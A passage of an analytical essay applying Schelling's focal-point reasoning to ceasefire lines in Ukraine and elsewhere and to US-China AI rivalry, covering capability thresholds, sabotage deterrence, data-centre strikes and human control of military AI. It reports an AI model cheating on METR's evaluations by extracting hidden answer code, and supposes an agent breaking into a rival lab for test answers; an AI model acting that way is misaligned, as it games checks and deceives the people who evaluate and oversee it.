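The size of the change is hard to dispute, but its cause is less certain. Nuclear weapons, American power and the declining economic value of farmland could all have made conquest less attractive over the same period. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Dan Altman found that attempts to take over whole countries had become rare, but governments continued to seize small areas. A norm against taking any territory by force should have discouraged both.

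David Carter and Hein Goemans came closer to Schelling's argument in *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011). They studied borders created by transfers of territory in the twentieth century. Those that followed an earlier administrative frontier had fewer territorial disputes later, and these disputes were less likely to involve military force. Carter and Goemans think that such frontiers help people on both sides know what to expect. A familiar line also has practical advantages, because roads, courts and tax offices already fit it. Governments may find it easier to use an old line when they are already on fairly good terms, which would make old lines seem to prevent more conflict than they do.

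Old lines can also lead to new disputes. In *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* (2016), Scott Abramson and David Carter compared Europe's historical borders with later territorial claims and found that states were more likely to claim land where a different border had once run. A former border gives a government a ready-made demand, with a definite limit that both its supporters and its enemy can understand. A single earlier border may help to end a war, but if a region has had several, each government can choose the one that suits it.

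### When several answers stand out

Diplomats often have to choose between several prominent answers. In negotiations over Sudan's oil, the southern rebels wanted 60% of the revenue from southern wells for the south, while the government in Khartoum wanted to keep 90%, leaving the south 10%. Splitting the difference would have given the south 35%, but in 2004 the two sides settled on equal shares. Both rules were familiar, so familiarity alone can't explain the choice.

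An unusual ratio can become prominent if an earlier proposal used it. In 1994 outside powers suggested dividing Bosnia 51 to 49 between a Bosniak–Croat federation and the Bosnian Serbs. After a year of fighting, the same ratio became the basis of the Dayton talks in 1995. Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *To End a War* (1998) that the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, begged for "rocks, swamps, hills" to bring the Serb share up to 49%. Milošević seems to have cared more about reaching 49% than about which land he got.

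Even a river can offer several possible borders. Iran and Iraq had long disputed whether their border ran along the Iranian bank of the Shatt al-Arab or down its deepest channel. President Tubman of Liberia accepted a border on the right bank of the Cavally River, then learned that he had given the whole river to Ivory Coast, because geographers name the banks as they appear to someone looking downstream.

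A compromise can also become the starting point for another compromise. In Western Sahara, Morocco wanted full integration and the Polisario Front wanted independence. Morocco proposed autonomy as a middle course, and a commentator later suggested joint sovereignty, roughly halfway between autonomy and independence. A government that offers the midpoint risks its opponent treating that offer as the government's new opening position. If they then split the remaining difference, the government has given up three-quarters of what was in dispute instead of half.

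### Ukraine's four lines

The war in Ukraine has at least four prominent lines at which it could stop.

| Line | What marks it | Who has supported it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1991 borders | Ukraine's borders at independence, which Russia accepted by treaty | Ukraine, in its peace plan of 2022 | Russia would have to leave Crimea and everything else it has taken since 2014 |
| The lines of February 2022 | Where Russian forces stood before the full invasion | Ukraine, in the talks of March 2022 | Russia would have to give up all its gains since then |
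| The current front | Where the armies stand | Ukraine, for a ceasefire | Russia refuses to stop before a final settlement |
| The limits of the four annexed regions | The boundaries of Ukrainian provinces | Russia, explicitly since June 2024 | Ukraine would have to leave land that it still holds |

Ukraine's position has moved from older lines towards the current front line. President Volodymyr Zelensky calls an offer to "stay and stop where we are" a "very big compromise", according to Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy Says Ukraine Ready for Ceasefire on Front Line*. The offer concerns only where the shooting would stop. He would not recognise Russia's annexations, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026).

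President Vladimir Putin wants a different line, and he defends it in terms close to Schelling's. On 12 November 2026 he told American envoys that the only possible line was the state border, because it would be "clear and obvious: here are we, and here are you," according to CNA's *Putin suggests no Ukraine compromise in meeting with US envoys*. He rejected "grey," or demilitarised, zones between the armies. By the state border he means the outer limits of Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, which Russia annexed in 2022 without fully controlling them. Ukraine and most other governments recognise the 1991 border instead. The two sides could therefore agree that a border is the obvious place to stop and still disagree by hundreds of kilometres about where it lies.

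The research on administrative frontiers can't settle this, because the 1991 border and the limits of the annexed regions are both old administrative lines. The border separated Soviet republics, and the regions' limits are boundaries between Ukrainian provinces.

Russia has also given Ukraine reason to doubt that it would stop at the line it demands. UA.News' *Putin Rejects a Demilitarized Zone and Demands Full Control Over Four Regions* (2026) summarises an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The day before Putin spoke, his negotiator Vladimir Medinsky had refused to exchange any territory and said that Russia would keep expanding a "security zone" in the Sumy and Kharkiv regions, which lie outside the annexed provinces. If Russia wants land beyond its own "only" line, a Ukrainian withdrawal to that line might not end its demands.

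Washington has proposed a compromise, a demilitarised zone in Donbas, which usually means Donetsk and Luhansk, according to Ukrainian officials cited in Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). A partisan Ukrainian analysis, OBOZ.UA's *Что стоит за ультиматумом Путина о выходе ВСУ с Донбасса* (2026), warns against using the word "Donbas" because it originally meant a coal basin that extends into three other regions. Russia could accept a withdrawal from "Donbas" and then demand the rest of the basin. Negotiators could avoid this problem by naming the provinces, whose boundaries are exact. They would still have to persuade Ukraine to leave territory in Donetsk that OBOZ.UA puts at about 4,950 square kilometres and describes as including the country's most heavily fortified region.

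The front is a simpler stopping place, as it was in Korea, but Russia and Ukraine don't agree on where it is. Russia said in the summer that it had captured the city of Kostiantynivka, and Ukraine says the fighting there continues. They would have to settle that dispute before a ceasefire "where we are." Putin also objects to a ceasefire coming before a settlement. Meduza reported in October that he told an interviewer the talks should settle security "in a final form, not as a result of a pause in hostilities."

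If the war in Ukraine ends at the front, that alone won't show that the front was a focal point, because exhaustion would also stop the fighting there. A Russian withdrawal from the land it holds in Sumy and Kharkiv to the old border would be stronger evidence of a focal point, especially if Russia could have stayed.

In early December 2026 no such agreement was in sight. Fakti.bg's *Witkoff* reported that the American-mediated talks in Abu Dhabi in November had brought no breakthrough, that territory and security guarantees were still the main disputes, and that nobody had set a date for another round. President Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, then met British, French and German officials in Washington, according to Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers of Britain* (2026). Meduza's *U.S. Secretary of State Rubio privately told NATO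 allies he doubts Putin* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio doubted Russia was willing to negotiate an end to the war. Kushner was more hopeful, saying that the leaders' public positions differed greatly from their private ones. If he is right, their public statements are a poor guide to which line each would accept.

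## Can rivals find a line in AI capabilities that rise smoothly?

Some strategists expect governments competing over artificial intelligence to face a choice similar to that of an army deciding where to stop. If one country were about to build much more capable AI than its rivals, the rivals might use force or sabotage to prevent it, so the leading country might want to stop just short of provoking them. Both sides would need some idea of where that point lay, but they have no equivalent of an old border that an army can find on a map.

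The fears centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most intellectual work, and on superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Schelling's reasoning suggests a pessimistic argument about both:

- Enemies who cannot negotiate can settle only on limits that differ in kind from the alternatives.
- AI capability rises by degrees, on many scales at once.
- No level of capability therefore stands out as the point where one side should stop or the other should act.

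The claim about limits is slightly too strong, because a point on a scale can also work as a limit if something else makes it stand out. A half share, for example, stands out because it divides something equally. So the argument fails if AI progress has a natural break that rivals would notice, or if people can create one by naming it.

### How smooth is the progress?

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the highest score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The scale puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 because Epoch chose that model as a reference point, so a rival would have no special reason to worry when a model passed 160. A change in the pace of progress also makes a poor limit, because it takes months of further results to confirm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped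 up* dates one such change, a 90% acceleration, to April 2024.

Being overtaken might seem a more natural threshold, since equality stands out on any scale. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has passed between models 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. The lead has not passed between countries, however. By Epoch AI's count, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, or about eight points at the current pace.

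If China closed that gap, the two governments might disagree about when it happened. Epoch scored three successive leading models at 142.7, 144.6 and 147.1, but the margin of error for the second ran from 142.6 to 147.3 and overlapped the margins for the other two.

Measurements of a single model can differ much more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimates METR (2026) published depend on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

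| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the figures robust, but still judged, partly from test scores OpenAI shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A foreign government would probably have to judge this without OpenAI's help.

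The software around a model also affects its score. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its private reasoning between moves. The foundation published both scores on the same day and thought each answered a reasonable question.

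A government could easily read such results in a way that confirms its fears. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles," so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, faced a version of this problem when they had to judge whether the technical claims they were given were true before they could decide what to do.

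There is also evidence against smooth progress. With the simpler software, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, and ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change." The press widely compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but only Sol's score in that comparison came from the simpler software, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Averaging dozens of tests can hide a jump in one of them, so the smooth line on Epoch's index doesn't prove that every capability rises smoothly, including the few that might frighten a rival.

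A sudden jump in AI capabilities could serve as a limit only if both governments already knew which test to watch. Few people would start a war over a jump in puzzle-game scores, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. A jump in the ability to disable air defences would be more alarming, but the country that achieved it would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### Would fully automated research be a break in kind?

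The most plausible natural line is the point at which AI systems do AI research without people. "Fully automated" is as simple as "no nuclear weapons," and crossing that line could matter enormously if each generation of AI then built the next.

An invented example shows how a smooth rise could end in something like a break. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI does its share of the work almost instantly. If AI does 90% of the work, people need ten days for the rest. At 99% they need one day, and at 100% the project no longer waits for people at all. The share of work that AI does has risen steadily, but the last percentage point removes a limit on speed that every earlier point only loosened. (Real experiments also need computing time, which would soften the effect.)

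An outsider would struggle to tell when a laboratory's research had become fully automated. The laboratory could keep one employee to approve each step and truthfully deny that it had reached that point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expects the speed-up that AI gives researchers to grow smoothly. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a developer could therefore advance gradually without any single step obviously crossing the line.

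OpenAI's definition makes the break a matter of degree. Under the company's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement by producing a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. A rival could just as reasonably have chosen a quarter or a tenth. METR did not think Sol had reached this level.

Like the rule against secret agents, a line drawn at automated research is easy for both sides to think of but hard to check. Automated research is an exception to the claim that AI offers no differences in kind, but the line may be of little use to a government that has to decide whether a rival has already crossed it.

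### Can a number or a label become focal?

Governments have already set thresholds on one measure of AI, the computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26, ten times the EU threshold. President Trump revoked the order, but a 2025 California law uses the same figure.

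Such numbers are somewhat prominent because they are round and lawmakers have published them. But there are many powers of ten, which is why Schelling's respondents often failed to match when they named sums of money. An American official might think first of 10^26 and a European one of 10^25, and neither law gives a Chinese official much reason to prefer one number to the other. Crossing either threshold triggers legal duties, but neither law requires developers to stop there, and they have trained many models beyond the lower one.

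Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what rivals fear. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less money and equipment than comparable American models. A government watching only chips and data centres could miss such an advance. It could also take a stockpile of chips as evidence of a race to superintelligence when the owner was planning an ordinary national cloud service.

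Companies have tried to define levels by what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment calls these levels "tripwires," capabilities dangerous enough to require costly precautions. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a fairly detailed framework of this kind. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack. Roughly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. "Many" is as open to argument as Pakistan's "large part" of an air force. Even OpenAI, which had defined the level, did not treat it as a place to stop, and began releasing Astra two days after the announcement with restrictions on its cyber capabilities.

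Schelling's puzzles give some reason to think a name could work anyway. His players accepted a mediator's split of the money, and most accepted a letter their partner had proposed, even though another letter would have paid them more. But each group heard only one proposal, could not reply to it, and knew that the other side had heard it too. AI companies publish several rival frameworks, rewrite them, and decide for themselves when their models qualify. A foreign government would have to believe that OpenAI had neither missed a dangerous capability nor exaggerated one to promote a product.

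Repetition might still help. If Washington and Beijing both used one number or label in public, and each saw the other take it seriously, officials might come to expect a reaction at that level simply because everyone else expected one.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some strategists think governments can manage without an exact line. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A country that tried to dominate its rivals through AI would expect them to wreck its project. They would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

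In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals would act to stop a country from gaining sole control of superintelligence. That country might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and they could not rely on a promise that it would not use them. Rivals also have the means to act, because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and most AI laboratories have poor security. Since governments will be tempted to attack in any case, Hendrycks and Khoja want them to agree on a ladder of responses, discuss their red lines and accept inspections, so that fewer attacks come as a surprise.

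The main objection is that nobody can say what would trigger an attack. In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sees "no obvious threshold" and expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists unclear red lines among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that AI improves broadly. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a government could not easily forbid progress in AI research without also forbidding progress in programming. Inspections would help to tell the two apart, but the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, and that threat is weak until inspectors can show that someone has crossed the line.

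Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they did draw a line at fully automated AI research. They think such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They concede that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, but deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no enemy has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their red lines through talks and, if talks failed, they could use early sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

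The power grid is weak evidence, since a rival may have had no reason to attack it. A vague threshold like Pakistan's is also better for deterring an enemy from starting than for stopping it partway. AI companies are already advancing, so a government that wanted to keep most of the benefits would have to guess how much further it could safely go.

Sabotage can also fail as a message, even if, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked. A developer who mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about anyone's red line, and one who suspects sabotage but cannot tell who did it may draw the wrong conclusion. Open attacks would be clearer but much more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if laboratories became good at resisting covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would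 remain.

### If there is no line

The lack of a line could make preventive action less likely. A minister who wanted to bomb a data centre would have to explain why the government should do it this month after tolerating slightly weaker models last month. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, stresses that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence. That country's rivals could therefore wait for clearer evidence of danger. Mazarr expects capabilities to arrive unevenly as well as gradually, so no side will gain complete dominance at any single moment, and he thinks leaders will see this and hesitate.

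A coalition would find it even harder to act. Suppose three allies each think an attack may become necessary within six months, but have no reason to prefer one month to another. If each picks a month at random to prepare for, the chance that all three pick the same one is 1 in 36. Allies can talk, but those who disliked attacking could always argue for waiting a little longer. The coalition of 1991, by contrast, had a single event to respond to, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

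A country willing to act alone does not need to coordinate with anyone. Uranium enrichment also rises by degrees, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 even though there was no agreed enrichment level at which other governments would have expected an attack. A gradual rise may also spread the danger over time without reducing it, because a small risk each month adds up. In an invented example, a sudden breakthrough carries a 30% chance of an attack, while gradual progress carries a 1% chance each month. Over five years, the chance of an attack on the gradual path is about 45%. That path is safer over the same period only if the monthly chance stays below about 0.6%.

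The lack of a line also makes it hard for the leading country to reassure its rivals. Like Schelling's bargainer at 49%, a government that promised to stop at 170 on Epoch's index would have trouble explaining why it would not go on to 171. Its rivals would have little reason to believe the promise, and each new model would renew their fear. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, and that uncertainty about when rivals will act increases the pressure to strike early. Mazarr and two colleagues had the same worry about MAIM, which they thought could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

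Which effect is stronger probably depends on what leaders expect. RAND researchers quoted in the newsletter Import AI judged preventive attack most likely if leaders believed that AGI would bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected it to arrive quickly and leave the first country permanently ahead. Mazarr sees little sign so far that American or Chinese officials think this way. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months could come to seem a massive strategic advantage and provoke strikes. It also warns that nobody knows what states' red lines on AI are.

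### Limits on strength

Wartime limits of the kind Schelling studied restrain what armies do. The United States did not bomb China's airfields in Manchuria, but China could go on adding aircraft to them. A limit on AI capability would restrain how strong a country becomes. Such a limit is harder to enforce by retaliation, because a country can usually answer a gas attack with gas but may be unable to punish a rival that has secretly gained a large lead in AI.

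In Myerson's example of two successive games, a player who cheats gains 2 and then loses 3 to retaliation. Suppose cheating also makes the player stronger, with some chance of escaping retaliation altogether. If that chance is greater than one in three, the expected loss falls below 2 and the player gains by cheating. Even a perfectly clear limit would then fail, because one side would no longer prefer to keep it.

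Rivals also can't easily give up a capability once they have it. An army can withdraw to a river in view of its enemy, but researchers who have learned how to build a better model can't show that they have forgotten how.

Governments have limited their own strength before, usually through treaties with detailed rules and some way to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes this approach to AI. It notes that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit, but it spells out when members could act against a forbidden project, with narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort. Negotiators could set an arbitrary ceiling on computing in such a treaty, as New START did for warheads, provided that each side could check the other's compliance.

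## Could limits on what AI rivals do serve as lines instead?

Rivals who can't agree on how capable an AI system should be allowed to become might still agree on what they won't do to each other or let their systems do. The "no gas" rule didn't limit how many soldiers an army could kill, and a rule against bombing data centres wouldn't limit what anyone built inside them.

Schelling left no checklist, but his argument implies five tests for a limit on conduct:

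- It is discrete, or different in kind.
- It has no close substitutes.
- Both sides can see a breach.
- Both sides would rather keep the limit than lose it.
- Crossing it is plainly a choice, so neither side mistakes an accident for a decision.

The table gives rough answers for five possible limits between the United States and China in peacetime.

| Limit | Discrete | No close substitutes | Visible breach | Both prefer it | Plainly a choice |
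|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical attack on data centres | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Probably | Usually |
| No sabotage of training or theft of models | Partly | No | Rarely | Doubtful | Often unclear |
| Human control over nuclear use | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| No AI development without people | In words only | No | No | Doubtful | Not always |
| Halt to the largest training runs | Only if total | No | Partly | Disputed | Yes |

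### Data centres have already come under fire

Early in its 2022 invasion, Russia fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre, according to Microsoft. In the war with Iran, drones struck two of Amazon's commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and another drone landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) attributes the drones to Iran, though Amazon did not say whose they were. Iran may not have chosen these targets, since stray weapons had hit several Gulf cities, according to ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026).

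In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The announcement removed most of the doubt about their intentions. Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

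Neither side seems to have treated the strikes as a new kind of war. Williams (2026), in *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, reported that Iran called the July attack a reply to American strikes on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, which treats a data centre like any other civilian site. The stated purpose of the American strikes he reported that day was instead to protect merchant ships. A general rule against attacking data centres therefore lacks the unbroken record of the rule against using nuclear weapons.

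But the Amazon sites provided ordinary cloud services, in third countries, during a war. No government has openly bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime to slow its AI research. If China fired a missile at a data centre in Virginia, or the United States fired one at a data centre in Guizhou, it would also cross the much older threshold of attacking the other's homeland. The limit on attacking data centres looks strong between these two countries mainly because it coincides with that threshold, so it would be weaker for American data centres in the Gulf.

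The limit would also protect what a frightened rival most wants to destroy, as Iran's nuclear sites were for Israel. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might no longer prefer to keep the limit. The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage depends on a willingness to cross the limit as a last resort.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a limit on hidden conduct is an understanding that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. They said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. They also set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime.

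The promise ruled out stealing secrets to help companies but did not cover ordinary espionage on behalf of a government. Earlier that year, the American government had discovered that hackers, whom its officials linked to China, had taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, publicly expressed grudging admiration for the operation.

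The evidence on compliance is mixed. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reported that successful break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for its government fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, which included the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into American technology and pharmaceutical firms that began the day after the announcement.

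By late 2018, American officials were openly saying that China had broken its word. That December, the Justice Department charged two men with a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer networks, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied stealing trade secrets.

Judgements differ partly because people count different things. Those who count detected break-ins see a large improvement, but that number also falls when intruders get better at avoiding detection, and much of the work had passed from the army to the more careful ministry. To judge whether China kept the promise, people also have to establish why it took each file, because plans for an aircraft engine, for example, are useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer. The timing is also open to argument, since by 2018 relations had worsened and Beijing had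 less to lose from American sanctions.

The same ambiguity about purpose would weaken a promise about AI. Both governments treat AI as a matter of national security, so an agency that stole a model for its army could say the 2015 rule did not apply.

### Sabotage and stolen models

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. "Don't steal weights" is as simple to state as "no gas," but theft has close substitutes. A rival can hire away engineers, or send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in 2025. The country that is behind also has more to gain from theft, so the two sides have different incentives to keep the rule.

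Sabotage is hard to separate from milder ways of slowing a rival. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and two days before Trump met Xi in November 2026 it tightened the rules on Chinese firms that rent such chips in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In December, the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby denied that Washington was seeking China's "strangulation," according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Export controls differ in kind from sabotage because they are public and destroy nothing, but the government they target may care more about the delay than the method.

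A hidden limit can also fail when both sides keep it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an ordinary fault in a training run looks enough like sabotage for the victim to retaliate. Over two years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 71%. If better investigators cut the monthly chance to 1%, it falls to about 21%. (These figures are invented.)

Rivals could forbid damage but tolerate spying. The superpowers did something similar in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with the means, chiefly satellites, that each used to monitor their arms control agreements. Spying on laboratories might even calm a rival if it learned that it was not far behind. But an intruder who can copy files can often alter them too, whereas a satellite can't damage what it photographs. Ben Buchanan makes the general point in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a government that finds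 an intruder in its networks can't tell whether he came to spy or to prepare an attack.

### When nobody gave the order

Cyber weapons have spread further than their owners planned before. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments later attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Russian ones. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also attack targets that no person chose. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code. Suppose that, in a more serious case, a Chinese company told an agent to improve a model's test score, and the agent broke into an American laboratory to find the answers. The US government would see a theft, even though the Chinese government could truthfully say it had not ordered one.

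Governments could hold each other responsible for whatever their countries' agents do, which would remove the excuse and encourage companies to supervise the agents. But a government would then have to answer for accidents as if they were attacks. Governments could instead accept explanations, as the German commander did over the gas at Anzio, but they would need a quick way to send them and some reason to believe them. Accepting explanations would also give a dishonest government an excuse it could use repeatedly.

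### Keeping people in charge

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* mentions this agreement in its report on the 2026 summit. China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States four months before the agreement. The limit is simple, and neither leader had to give up anything he wanted, since few rulers would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

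However, neither side can check the other's command system, and self-interest may not always favour the limit. In the crisis game that Schneider and her colleagues ran, teams that feared hacking were inclined to let subordinates or machines launch. A president could also keep the final decision but base it entirely on a computer's warning. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would prevent this, but it might also rule out software that catches false alarms.

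According to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi extended the idea in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 by agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has defined a major operation or explained how anyone would monitor the rule. The rule could mean that a person approves a whole campaign once, or that a person approves every strike in it.

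The two governments may not even have the same rule in mind. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi says only that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control." The nuclear limit is narrower and much easier for two governments to understand the same way.

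A rule against developing AI without people is as easy to evade as any line drawn at fully automated research. A laboratory's employees might also come to approve whatever the system proposed, without anyone deciding to remove them from the work. A stricter rule that no AI system may contribute to building another would be more discrete, but it would forbid ordinary programming assistants and much AI safety research.

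### Stopping the largest training runs

A halt to training the world's largest models would easily pass the test of choice, because nobody trains one by accident. But the halt would need a number to define "largest". A total ban on training would avoid that problem, but it would also stop a hospital from building a model to read X-rays. A cap at the size of today's largest model is more promising, because the status quo often stands out, as the front line does in a ceasefire. But companies often keep the size of their training runs secret, and satellites can find a data centre without showing what its chips are doing. The cap would also preserve the American lead, so China would have less reason to accept it.

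Campaigners proposed a limit of this kind in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The limit was public and based on a model everyone in the industry knew, but the leading laboratories carried on. Each company would have had to stop without knowing whether the others would.

Later proposals rely less on a single landmark:

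- The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or help people do. It left the list to them, but its suggestions included a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons.
- The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support.
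- "Pacing the Frontier" was the title of an open letter in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries.

The prohibition is all-or-nothing in form, but nobody can say in advance where the forbidden capability begins, and both conditions for lifting the ban are matters of degree. A pace is also a matter of degree. Amodei's outside evaluators address a different weakness, since they could see what a satellite can't. They would reassure a foreign government only if it trusted them, and Anthropic's Chinese competitors would have to let evaluators in too.

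Others reject any slowdown. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Supporters of a halt can answer that neither country would lose its relative position if both stopped. That holds only if each side can check that the other has stopped, and it does not address the deaths that Andreessen says a delay would cause.

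This disagreement matters less for most of the other limits. A country can develop AI as fast as it likes without bombing a data centre or giving a computer control of its missiles. Trump was ready to discuss human control in the same week that he rejected regulation, which suggests that limits on conduct may be politically easier than limits on progress.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

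The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that after Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry welcomed further exchanges but said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

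Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* put the next session on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of that session by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump had announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails," but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details.

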